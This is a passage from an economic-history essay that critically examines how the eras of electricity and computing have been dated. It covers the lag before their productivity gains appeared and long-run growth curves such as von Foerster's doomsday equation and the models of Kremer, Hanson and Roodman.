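The straight line makes the 1894 date look more precise than it is. Jovanovic and Rousseau think that electricity's adoption kept accelerating until about 1905, so its share probably followed an upward curve in the 1890s. If the share had grown from 0.1 to 2.35 percent at a constant percentage rate, it would have reached one percent in 1897. The evidence supports a start in the 1890s better than it supports any particular year. Nobody could have calculated the date in 1894 either, because the line needs a figure from the end of the decade.

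The measure for computing is the annual share of computer equipment and software in the capital stock of each of 62 sectors. It includes mainframes, personal computers, printers, storage devices and all kinds of software. The share reached one percent in the median sector in 1971.

A different weakness of that date is that it depends on prices. Jovanovic and Rousseau valued all capital at 1996 prices, when a given amount of computing was far cheaper than it had been in earlier decades. Valuing old computers at these low prices makes them a smaller share of the capital stock than they were at the prices firms paid. If computers and software cost three times as much in 1971 as in 1996, relative to other capital, 1 percent of the stock at 1996 prices would be about 3 percent at 1971 prices, and the one-percent date would come earlier.

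The rule for when an era ends puts the end of the electricity era at about 1929 or 1930. Computing was still spreading when Jovanovic and Rousseau wrote, so its era had not ended. They think the American steam era must have ended by about 1899, since steam's share of manufacturing power was already falling. But the total amount of steam power can grow even as its share falls. In Britain, steam horsepower more than quadrupled between 1870 and 1907, and stationary engines made their largest contribution to growth in the decades around 1900.

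It can also be hard to tell a ceiling from a pause. Household adoption of electricity in the United States levelled off at nearly 70 percent in 1929, but started rising again a few years later. The Great Depression probably explains much of the pause. Someone applying the rule in the early 1930s would have thought that household electrification was complete when almost a third of homes still had no electricity.

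### Other thresholds

The date for electricity changes considerably with other thresholds, and Jovanovic and Rousseau give enough information to estimate those dates roughly. The median manufacturing sector got one percent of its power from electricity in 1894 and roughly two thirds in 1929. The table joins these points with a straight line and with a logistic curve that levels off at an assumed 75 percent.

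| Threshold in the median sector | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1894 | 1894 |
| 5% | 1896 | 1903 |
| 10% | 1899 | 1907 |
| 50% | 1920 | 1921 |

The logistic curve fits their description of rapid adoption between 1899 and 1919 and slower growth afterwards, but it accelerates for longer than they think adoption did. The true dates for the 5 and 10 percent thresholds therefore probably lie between the two columns. A 50 percent threshold gives nearly the same date in both columns, but it would start the electrical era in about 1920, only a decade before the same rule ends it.

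The start date for computing depends more on the threshold chosen. Computers and software made up less than a tenth of the total American capital stock in 2003. If Griliches's 10 percent threshold for hybrid corn were applied to that share, the computing era would not have begun by then, half a century after the first useful mainframes.

The date for computing also depends on the choice of the median sector. Six of the 62 sectors had passed 5 percent by 1975, while some did not adopt computers substantially until after 1985. A rule based on the leading sectors would probably put the start in the 1960s, and one based on the slowest would put it in the late 1980s. Electricity spread more evenly across manufacturing, so the choice of sector affects its date less.

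### What the shares measure

Electricity is measured by its share of horsepower and computing by its share of all capital, and British steam shows how much this difference can matter. In 1830 steam supplied 47 percent of Britain's power, but steam engines made up only about 1.5 percent of its capital stock, barely above Jovanovic and Rousseau's threshold.

One percent of capital therefore marks a much later stage of adoption than one percent of horsepower, at least for a technology that supplies power. If Jovanovic and Rousseau had measured electrical equipment as a share of all capital, they would almost certainly have dated the era later than 1894. For computing, a closer equivalent to the horsepower measure would be the share of calculations or record-keeping that firms did by computer. That share probably passed one percent long before 1971, though nobody seems to have a data series for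 it.

This weakens their conclusion that computing spread more slowly than electricity. They base it on the shapes of the two business curves, noting that electrification took 35 years while computing was still spreading. But electricity was replacing other ways of doing one job, while computers were competing with buildings and vehicles for a share of total investment. Household adoption is a fairer comparison because it measures the percentage of homes with each technology. By that measure, Americans took up personal computers about as fast as they had taken up electricity.

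### Niagara and the microprocessor

The start dates for electricity and computing both coincide with famous events. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start-up of the first hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls to 1894, and Intel introduced its 4004 microprocessor in 1971. This agreement between a measure of adoption and the history of invention appears to support both.

The order in which Jovanovic and Rousseau presented their argument gives some reason for doubt. In a 2003 draft, they began with the two events, remarked that the dates "coincide with periods of adoption", and introduced the one-percent standard only later, when discussing individual sectors. In the 2005 version, they moved the standard to the introduction and called it "another way to arrive at 1894 and 1971". In both versions, they found that electricity had reached about one percent in 1894 and then used the same percentage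 for computing.

If they chose one percent because it matched Niagara, that match is not evidence that the rule is right. The agreement with the microprocessor would still be some evidence, because the threshold was already fixed. But it is weaker than it appears, because computing has many possible milestones. Mainframes were in use by 1952, Intel produced the 8086 processor in 1978 and Microsoft developed its DOS operating system in 1980. Any threshold date between the early 1950s and 1980 would have fallen within about ten years of one of these or of the 4004.

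The microprocessor also cannot have caused the adoption that the rule detects, because the computers in firms' capital stock in 1971 were mostly mainframes and their accessories, bought before Intel's chip existed. The threshold therefore marks the spread of an older kind of computer, and the kind that later reached most offices and homes happened to appear in the same year.

Other evidence supports the two eras better, though not their exact starting years. American patents per person surged between 1900 and 1930 and again after 1977. The value of newly listed companies, as a share of the whole stock market, surged between 1895 and 1929 and again after 1977. Jovanovic and Rousseau expected both patterns, because a general-purpose technology should encourage new products and give new firms an advantage over established ones.

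These series do not depend on horsepower or computer prices, and they suggest that something changed in both periods. For computing, however, the change came six years after the threshold. Patenting also responds to the law and to the ends of wars, and two eras are too few to show that one percent generally marks a turning point.

### Counting new capital instead

Jovanovic and Rousseau also mention an alternative criterion from Cummins and Violante (2002), *Investment-Specific Technical Change in the US (1947-2000)*, which classifies a technology as general-purpose when its share of new capital reaches a critical level and industries have adopted it widely. As Jovanovic and Rousseau describe it, the criterion tests whether a technology qualifies, but it can't date an era without a specific percentage for the critical level.

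Since new capital is a flow, this criterion generally gives an earlier date than the same percentage of the stock. If a technology's share of investment grows at a steady rate r, and investment each year equals a fraction d of the capital stock, its eventual share of the stock is:

stock share = investment share × d / (d + r)

If d is 10 percent, r is 20 percent, and all kinds of capital wear out equally fast, the technology's share of the stock is a third of its share of investment and reaches any given level about five and a half years later. For electricity, this delay would be modest compared with the effect of raising the threshold from 1 percent to 50 percent.

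Because firms replace computers sooner than most other equipment, computers can take a large share of investment year after year while remaining a small share of the stock. An investment threshold therefore favours short-lived technologies. It could also wrongly signal a new era during a temporary boom, when firms buy a lot of equipment that they do not go on replacing.

Cummins and Violante require wide adoption, which keeps a boom in a single industry from being counted as a new era. They built quality-adjusted price indexes for 24 types of equipment and software and used them to estimate technical change in each industry. The quality of equipment and software improved by 4 percent a year over the postwar period and by more than 6 percent a year in the 1990s, with a similar acceleration in virtually every industry. This is good evidence that computing had become general-purpose by the 1990s,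 but it doesn't show that the era began then, since a technology can spread widely before its improvement speeds up.

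## Why do the gains come decades after the capacity?

American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not take off until after the First World War. The economic historian Paul David thought this delay could explain a puzzle of the 1980s, when computers were spreading through American offices and productivity was hardly growing. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he argued that firms gain little from a general-purpose technology until they have rebuilt their work around it, which can take decades. If he was right, a long precursor period is normal, and weak productivity figures are poor evidence that an era has not begun.

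### Forty years of electric motors

Electric motors supplied well under 0.5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories at the end of the 1880s, and about 50 percent by 1919, almost forty years after Edison's Pearl Street power station opened. The table shows this share alongside two productivity indexes (1879 = 100) that Devine (1983) took from the economist John Kendrick for *From Shafts to Wires*.

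| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by a little over 1 percent a year in each of the first two decades and by 5.6 percent a year in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, estimate that total factor productivity growth in manufacturing also jumped, from below 1 percent a year for about three decades to above 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Recovery from the war does not explain the jump, which remains when they compare the 1920s with the years before 1914.

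The spread of motors alone cannot explain the timing. Their share rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919 and by 25 in the following decade. If every factory that switched had gained the same amount, productivity would have risen about as much in both decades. By the 1920s, factories were getting more out of electricity, something else had changed, or both. David thinks it was both.

### From line shafts to separate motors

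In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor. Belts connected these "line shafts" to the machines below, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a room or the whole factory.

At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Factories then moved to "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines, so managers could shut down one department without stopping the rest. Finally, with "unit drive", each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared.

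Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, by Devine's figures. Even at the top of both ranges, the savings lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

Unit drive was valuable because it let manufacturers arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. With no overhead shafts to work around or rehang, they could also install cranes, improve the lighting and extend the building. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor of engineering, summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Manufacturers with disappointing results were probably less keen to report them, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

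Several obstacles kept unit drive rare until after the First World War. It often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines. One engineer called for this in 1904, but a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. Cheap power from utilities also arrived late. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, and David and Wright date the large fall in utilities' real prices to after 1914–17.

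In their view, the most important obstacle was that the old factories still worked. Replacing a serviceable steam-powered plant did not pay, so owners often just added motors to it. The investment boom of the 1920s gave firms a reason to build new plants, which they could design for unit drive from the start.

Nobody counted how many factories used unit drive, which weakens this history. Devine inferred its spread from engineers' debates, textbooks and the growth of utilities. Horsepower figures are an imperfect substitute because unit drive needed so much spare capacity. By the 1920s, electricity's share of horsepower probably overstated its share of the work, so the measure historians use to date the electrical era became less accurate just as the gains arrived.

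### What electrified mills gained

Data on individual factories provide a more direct test. In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron (2025) collected reports on 714 cotton mills in North Carolina, where the share of mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. He compared changes within each mill so that permanent differences between mills, such as location, would not distort the result. Mills that electrified raised output per worker by 10 percent and total factor productivity by 9 percent, relative to mills that did not.

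The details mostly support David. Extra machinery and power per worker explain little of the gain, which suggests it came from better organisation. Fully electrified mills were also much more productive than those that combined electricity with steam or water, but this is weaker evidence because the comparison does not control for permanent differences between mills. The best-run mills may have been the ones that converted completely.

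But a gain of 9 percent is far too small to explain the productivity growth of the 1920s. If 78 percent of mills electrify and each becomes 9 percent more productive, average productivity rises by 7 percent. Productivity in American manufacturing as a whole rose by 76 percent between 1919 and 1929. The mills were in one industry in one state, and a factory designed for electricity may have gained more than a converted one. Even so, the difference is so large that other changes probably contributed too.

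David and Wright propose a second cause. Before 1914 more than a million Europeans a year were moving to the United States. The war and then new laws ended this, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers for longer. David and Wright think this change was largely independent of electricity, but that the two reinforced each other because electrified plants were more vulnerable to mistakes and needed experienced workers.

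### Investment that comes first

Economists have turned David's history into more general models. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998), Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg assume that a general-purpose technology produces nothing without complementary components, such as machine tools built for electric motors. In a simplified version of their model, each production worker's output is:

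output per worker = λ · n^((1−α)/α)

Here λ is the quality of the technology and n is the number of components that people have developed for it. The parameter α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily one component can substitute for another.

If α is one half, output per worker is λ times n. Suppose the old technology has a λ of 1 and 100 components, and a new one arrives with a λ of 2. Despite its higher λ, the new technology yields less output per worker than the old one until it has 50 components. Until then, firms keep producing with the old technology while some of their workers leave production to develop components for the new one, so output and real wages stagnate or fall. When the new technology overtakes the old, firms switch and growth speeds up.

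Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt objected that this slump would begin as soon as the technology arrived, whereas real technologies seem to have little effect of any kind for years. They also doubted that research employs enough people for a shift into it to slow a whole economy. The American figures don't show a clear slump. Output per hour kept rising after 1899. Output per unit of capital fell, but it had been falling since 1879, before factories had electric motors. The model explains slow growth followed by fast growth better than it explains an actual decline.

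Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer a different mechanism in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms that adopt a new technology also invest in things that statisticians mostly don't count, such as retraining and new ways of organising work. Measured productivity falls at first, because the firms are using labour to produce assets that do not appear in output. It later rises, because those assets help produce goods but do not appear among the inputs.

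For example, suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce goods worth 1 a year. For five years it assigns 5 of them to redesigning its operations. Measured output drops to 95 with the same number of workers, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent. After five years, the 5 workers have built an asset worth 25 and return to making goods. If the asset earns 12 percent a year, output rises to 103, and measured productivity is 3 percent above where it started.

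The firm's true productivity never changed. In each of the five years it still produced 100, but 5 of that was an uncounted asset. Afterwards it used that asset as an input, which also went uncounted. It then took the firm more than eight years to recover the 25 it had given up.

For an economy in which many firms are doing this, the error in measured productivity growth is approximately:

error = s_K·g_K − s_I·g_I

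g_I is the growth rate of uncounted investment and s_I is its size relative to measured output. g_K is the growth rate of the stock of uncounted assets and s_K is the income they earn, again relative to measured output. Early in an era, investment is rising quickly and the stock earns little, so the error is negative. Later the stock is large and investment levels off, so the error is positive. In an economy that invests at a steady pace the two terms nearly cancel, so uncounted investment distorts growth rates only when its pace changes.

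The two theories have different consequences for ordinary people. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, an economy can actually become poorer for a while, whereas the J-curve could appear in the statistics even if total output, properly counted, never fell.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, review studies of computing that support the general idea but show the later gains are not guaranteed. Hospitals that adopted electronic medical records eventually cut costs if they were in cities with many health-technology workers. Hospitals without such workers nearby had much higher costs and little benefit even six years later.

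### Perez's phases

Neither model covers financial bubbles or politics in much depth, though both are central to Carlota Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). Perez divides each technological revolution into two periods of roughly two or three decades. In the first, installation, investors fund far more capacity in the new industries than anyone can yet use profitably. This period usually ends in a bubble. A crash and a crisis follow, during which governments and firms change the rules and habits that no longer suit the technology. In the second period, deployment, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy and most people finally benefit.

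In Carlota Perez's scheme, the precursor period serves a purpose because speculation that looks wasteful, such as railway mania or the dot-com boom, leaves behind tracks and cables that later users get cheaply. The scheme also gives observers a sign to look for besides productivity, because a financial crash should separate the build-up from the broad gains.

Perez's scheme fits David's example badly. She groups electricity with steel and heavy engineering in a revolution that began in 1875 and was fully mature before 1920. She places the 1920s in the installation period of the next revolution, that of oil, cars and mass production, which began with Ford's Model T in 1908. Her account would therefore lead one to expect the fastest productivity growth after the crash of 1929, but in David's history it came before. Factories in the 1920s could have been completing one revolution while investors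 were starting another, but if revolutions overlap like this, almost any period of fast or slow growth will fit some phase of one of them.

### The computer age in the statistics

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1948 and 1973, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, but by only 1.2 percent a year between 1979 and 1997.

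David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, sorted economists' explanations into three groups. Some economists thought statisticians were missing the gains, some thought enthusiasts had oversold computers, and some, including David, thought the economy was in the middle of a slow transition. He added that a transition also makes mismeasurement worse, because new products appear faster than statisticians can work out their value.

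A simpler explanation is that there were not yet enough computers. Daniel Sichel estimated that in 1987–93 income from hardware was 0.9 percent of national output and income from software was 0.7 percent, while the stocks of hardware and software grew by about 17 and 15 percent a year. Together they added about 0.26 percentage points to annual output growth (0.009 × 17 + 0.007 × 15).

David's figures are consistent with this. Computers provided about half a percent of the services of American business equipment in 1979 and 14 percent in 1990, so when Solow made his remark, computers had spread about as far through the economy as electricity had through factories at the start of the twentieth century. Firms often used personal computers as terminals for an old mainframe, much as mill owners had used electric motors to turn the old shafts.

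Sceptics thought the comparison failed because computers were spreading much faster than motors had. David replied that the share of factory drive horsepower from motors driving individual tools and machinery grew by 26.2 percent a year between 1899 and 1914, while computers' share of equipment services grew by 26.4 percent a year between 1979 and 1997. The match is less impressive than it looks because the periods have different lengths and David had to extrapolate the computer figures from 1992 to 1997.

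His account also leaves most of the slowdown unexplained. He cites estimates that total factor productivity growth fell from about 1.4 percent a year in 1929–66 to 0.04 percent in 1966–89. Computers were such a small part of business equipment in 1979 that the effort of adopting them can hardly have caused a slowdown that began in the late 1960s. The theory may explain why computers did not offset the slowdown, but something else was probably holding productivity back.

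The late gains that David hoped for had already begun when he wrote, but they lasted about a decade. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Syverson puts growth in output per hour at 2.8 percent a year in 1995–2004, close to its rate before 1973, and at 1.3 percent a year in 2005–15.

### The case against the concept

In *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* (2008), Alexander Field argued that economic history mostly doesn't need the concept of general-purpose technologies (GPTs). He thought the criteria were loose enough to admit a great many inventions, and that historians who explain growth by a few great technologies are likely to overlook the many smaller ones. In his work on the 1930s, he credits that decade's fast productivity growth to a wide range of advances, including better roads and new chemicals.

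David and Wright share part of this worry. They admit that the concept "may be getting out of hand", with proposed lists of general-purpose technologies that include lasers, the factory system and even chemical engineering. They respond by ranking technologies, placing Ford's assembly line and automated materials handling under electrification, which they call a general-purpose technology "of a higher order". This shortens the list, but it also credits electricity with the effects of inventions that did not always need it. Some of the new handling equipment had no electric parts.

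Comparisons between countries are a bigger problem for the theory. Ristuccia and Solomou's *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (2002) began from David and Wright's reading of the American 1920s. Their *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (2014) compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. All five countries electrified, but the paper found no general boost to productivity, and the gains varied widely between countries and industries.

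David and Wright had expected some variation. They compared the United States with Britain in 1999 and added Japan in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003). In their view, a technology's effect depends on what else is happening at the time, such as the American shortage of labour. This is plausible, but it makes the American case much less useful for forecasting. If a surge needs both electricity and an unusual labour market, historians cannot count on a similar technology alone to produce one in another country or a later period.

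Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer challenged the American case itself in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2019). David and Wright had found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups in the 1920s. They compared this to yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise, and took it as a sign of a common cause. Bakker and colleagues agreed that growth was broad, but their new estimates for 1899–1941 pointed to many separate sources of innovation, and they rejected the idea that a dominant technology such as electricity drove the growth.

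Damron reports that estimates by David and by Bakker and colleagues attribute between a quarter and half of manufacturing's productivity growth in 1919–29 to electrification. Productivity grew by nearly 6 percent a year in manufacturing and by about 2 percent a year in the private economy as a whole. If manufacturing was a quarter of the economy, electric power in factories contributed between 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth, or roughly a fifth to a third. Probably no other single technology contributed more, but most of the growth came from other sources.

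Robert Gordon accepts that electricity was a great invention but doubts that computing belongs in the same class. In *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000), he argued that the productivity revival after 1995 came mostly from the business cycle and from factories making computers and other durable goods, with no lasting improvement in the rest of the economy. Kevin Stiroh's *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* (2002) is a good reply. He found that productivity growth in industries that used computers heavily, including those that did not make them, had sped up more than in other industries.

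Gordon's later version of the argument is stronger. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he accepts that the revival was real but treats it as a one-time gain. Offices replaced paper with computers and connected them to the internet, and most had finished by about 2004. Syverson had suggested in *Will History Repeat Itself?* (2013) that a second wave might come, because productivity growth in the electrical era sped up after 1915, slowed after 1924 and sped up again after 1932. But the electrical slowdown lasted eight years, and the one that began in 2005 lasted longer.

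### What would refute the theory?

Nobody can refute a bare claim that a technology's gains are still coming. David comes close to making such a claim, because he says that a transition takes decades and that its benefits are "neither assured" nor automatic. A surge in gains would confirm his view, but the lack of one would not count against it.

The delay could also be measured in years or by the technology's share of equipment. The surge in manufacturing began 37 years after the first power station. If computing's delay was the same length and started with the microprocessor in 1971, its surge was due in 2008, in the middle of a weak period for productivity. If the share of equipment is the right measure, the surge was due when computers reached roughly the share that motors had in 1919. By David's extrapolation, computers were at nearly 38 percent in 1997, so the revival came a little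 early but at roughly the right time. Supporters and sceptics can each pick the measure that suits their case, so a fair test has to set the measure beforehand.

More specific versions of the theory are easier to test. David's history implies that reorganised factories gained much more than those that merely bought motors. If Damron had found that partly electrified mills did just as well as fully electrified ones, that would have been strong evidence against it. The J-curve explanation requires evidence of the missing investment. It would fail if firms were spending little on retraining and redesign, or if that spending levelled off and measured productivity still did not rise within a reasonable time. Economists who believe that AI is now leaving the low part of its J-curve could state in advance how much uncounted investment they think has occurred and when it should raise measured productivity.

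## Can the long curve of population and output date the next era?

Productivity figures usually cover one country for a century or two. Some researchers have tried to date the next transition from a much longer record, the world's population or total output over thousands of years. Growth has sped up over that span. World population took more than a thousand years to double after AD 1, but less than forty after 1950.

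If the growth rate of a population or an economy rises with its size, its growth is hyperbolic, and a curve fitted to it reaches infinity at a finite date. No real population or economy can become infinite, but that date might still show roughly when the old growth pattern has to change.

### The doomsday equation

The best-known attempt came from three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, proposed that humans are an exception. Because people communicate and cooperate, a larger population might cope better with its environment and so grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and obtained:

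N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and N goes to infinity. That point falls on Friday, 13 November 2026.

The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so naming a day was a joke. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not believe that the human race would multiply to infinity, and used the equation to argue for birth control. But the curve fit well, with the estimates typically differing from it by about 7 percent. Von Foerster and his co-authors also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, and Napoleon to within 30.

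| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 |

The actual population figures up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). For three decades after 1960, population was higher than von Foerster's equation predicted. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern says it fell below the prediction in about 1993, according to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). The two accounts barely differ, since actual and predicted population were nearly equal at about that time. The predicted date has now passed.

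The equation had stopped working earlier. It implies average growth of about 1.6 percent a year in the 1960s, 1.9 percent in the 1970s and 2.4 percent in the 1980s. By Kremer's figures, actual growth was 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 percent. The totals showed nothing wrong until the 1990s, but a comparison of growth rates could have revealed the break at least ten years sooner.

Population growth slowed because families had fewer babies once more of their children survived, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026). Von Foerster and his co-authors had written that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the rate is now slightly below half. The United Nations projects that population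 will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

Population was bound to depart from the equation at some point, because by 2020 the equation implied population growth of 14 percent a year. Even if nobody died, growth that fast would have required every woman and girl, whatever her age, to give birth about once every three and a half years.

The 5.5-year margin measured how precisely the 24 estimates located the date, assuming the equation continued to hold, so it did not account for the chance that the equation would fail.

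### More people, more ideas

The economist Kremer later offered a mechanism for the acceleration. Inventing something takes the same effort however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of having a useful idea, twice as many people will produce twice as many ideas, and technology will improve twice as fast. For most of history, better technology fed more people without making them much richer for long, and the larger population then had more ideas.

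In symbols, technology grows at a rate g·p, where p is population and g is research productivity per person. Population grows in proportion to technology, at a rate c·p, where c combines g with the effect of crowding on a fixed amount of land. A growth rate proportional to the level means that the yearly increase is proportional to the square of the level:

dp/dt = c·p²

Dividing both sides by p² shows that 1/p falls by c every year, so if the population starts at p₀:

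1/p = 1/p₀ − c·t

The right-hand side reaches zero, and population reaches infinity, when t = 1/(c·p₀). Since c·p₀ is the growth rate at the start, the time left is one divided by that rate. If population starts out growing at 1 percent a year, it reaches infinity in 100 years, and at 2 percent it does so in 50. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, because its rate stays the same.

In Kremer's simplest regression, each extra billion people adds 0.524 percentage points to yearly population growth. Starting from 3.019 billion people in 1960, population would become infinite in 2023. Kremer used estimates going back a million years, and they give nearly the same date as the 1960 paper's data.

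Kremer did not expect the curve to continue. Population can grow only so fast, and once technology improves faster than that, income per person rises. Richer people tend to have fewer children, so population growth eventually falls. His full model includes the slowdown that proved the doomsday equation wrong, though he built it three decades after the slowdown began.

Kremer also tested the mechanism without using the curve. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. If larger populations have more ideas, the regions with the most land should have advanced furthest by 1500, when European voyages reconnected them. The regions ranked as predicted, with the Old World first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The chance of four regions falling in that order by luck is 1 in 24.

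The amounts fit much less well. For the model to reach the Old World's population density by 1500, the effect of population on growth would have to be about six times as strong as in Kremer's simplest regression. Even then, the model gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, when they had about 0.36. Kremer suggests several reasons for the mismatch, including differences in land quality. His evidence that more people meant faster progress is fairly good, but dating the next era requires knowing how much faster.

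### A series of steps

If output follows a hyperbola, growth speeds up all the time and no year stands out as the start of the Industrial Revolution. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson instead reads the same history as a series of distinct eras, each with its own start. He treats the world economy as a combination of several economies, each growing at a constant rate. A faster-growing one can grow for a long time while it is too small to affect the total. Eventually it overtakes the old one, and growth in the whole economy speeds up.

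Hanson fitted two versions of his model to estimates of world output over two million years. The first adds the economies together. The second, which he prefers, lets each transition be sudden or gradual.

| Mode of growth | Doubling time, first version | Dominant from | Doubling time, second version | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
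| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The two versions fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent, but their dates for the start of the industrial mode differ by more than a century. The second dates industry's takeover to 2020 because it models the Industrial Revolution as a very slow transition that was still going on.

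Hanson predicted the next mode by assuming that it would resemble earlier ones. In the second version, each new mode had halved the doubling time 7.2 to 7.9 times. If the next mode did the same to the current doubling time of 6.3 years, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He estimated the timing from the number of times output had doubled under each earlier mode, which put the next transition in 1976 or 1996. The first version gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, or 2162 if the evolution of animal brains counts as an earlier mode. Hanson concluded that a new mode might arrive within a century.

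The predicted speed also changed as Hanson revised the model. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* gave a doubling time of between one month and four years. The final version of the paper, by his own summary, measures it in days. The later post *Testing My Growth Model* gives a month or less. One would expect estimates based on two or three transitions to vary this widely.

Enough time has passed to check part of the second version. In its equation, growth at the moment of takeover is the average of the old and new rates, which comes to about 5.5 percent a year in 2020, or a doubling every 13 years. World output took about 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, so the acceleration this version predicted for the early twenty-first century has not happened.

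Hanson also fitted a hyperbola to the same data, which had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favours his modes, though less than the errors suggest, because each version of his model has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three.

Unlike a smooth curve, Hanson's account includes a precursor period that could be measured. If a new mode starts small, observers could look for activities already growing as fast as the whole economy later will. Hanson found one possible case in the past. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. But he noted that fast-growing activities almost always slow down once the size of the economy limits them. In 1750, no one could have known that journals mattered more than other fast-growing activities.

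### A curve with chance in it

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, went back to the smooth curve and added randomness. An epidemic might have delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, and he wanted a model that allowed for such accidents. Loosely stated, it is:

growth rate of output = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

Here Y is world output, s sets the overall speed, and δ covers influences such as depreciation. B determines the form of growth. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, as in Kremer's simple model. If B is above 0, output can reach infinity at a finite date.

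Using data from 10,000 BC onward, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The model fits history well, with most actual figures falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions from the preceding figure. Starting from output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite in the model is 2047, and the chance that it never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

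Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite, since that would violate the laws of physics. He uses the result to challenge the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less. In one of his readings, output may yet increase greatly, most plausibly because of AI. In another, growth could destroy something it depends on, such as natural resources, and the economy could collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest.

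Roodman's best argument is theoretical and does not depend on the ancient figures. Standard economic models give steady growth only because economists assume that something, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate that output doesn't affect. When Roodman let output affect every input, the economy almost always either sped up or decayed. In one pair of simulations, an economy whose scarce inputs started at 0.03117 exploded around 1800, while one that started a third of one percent lower, at 0.03107, stayed poor for good. This sensitivity supports his point about instability, but it also makes the model hard to use for dating the next era.

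The median of 2047 also depends on growth that the world has not had. Ignoring shocks and depreciation, the time left on such a curve is 1/(B × growth rate). For infinity to be 28 years away in 2019 with B at 0.55, output would have to have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year. It had averaged about 3.7 percent since 2000. Starting from the actual rate gives quite different dates:

| Value of B | Years left in 2019 | Date of infinity |
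|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91 | 2110 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 2069 |
| 1 | 27 | 2046 |

### How much of the record is guesswork?

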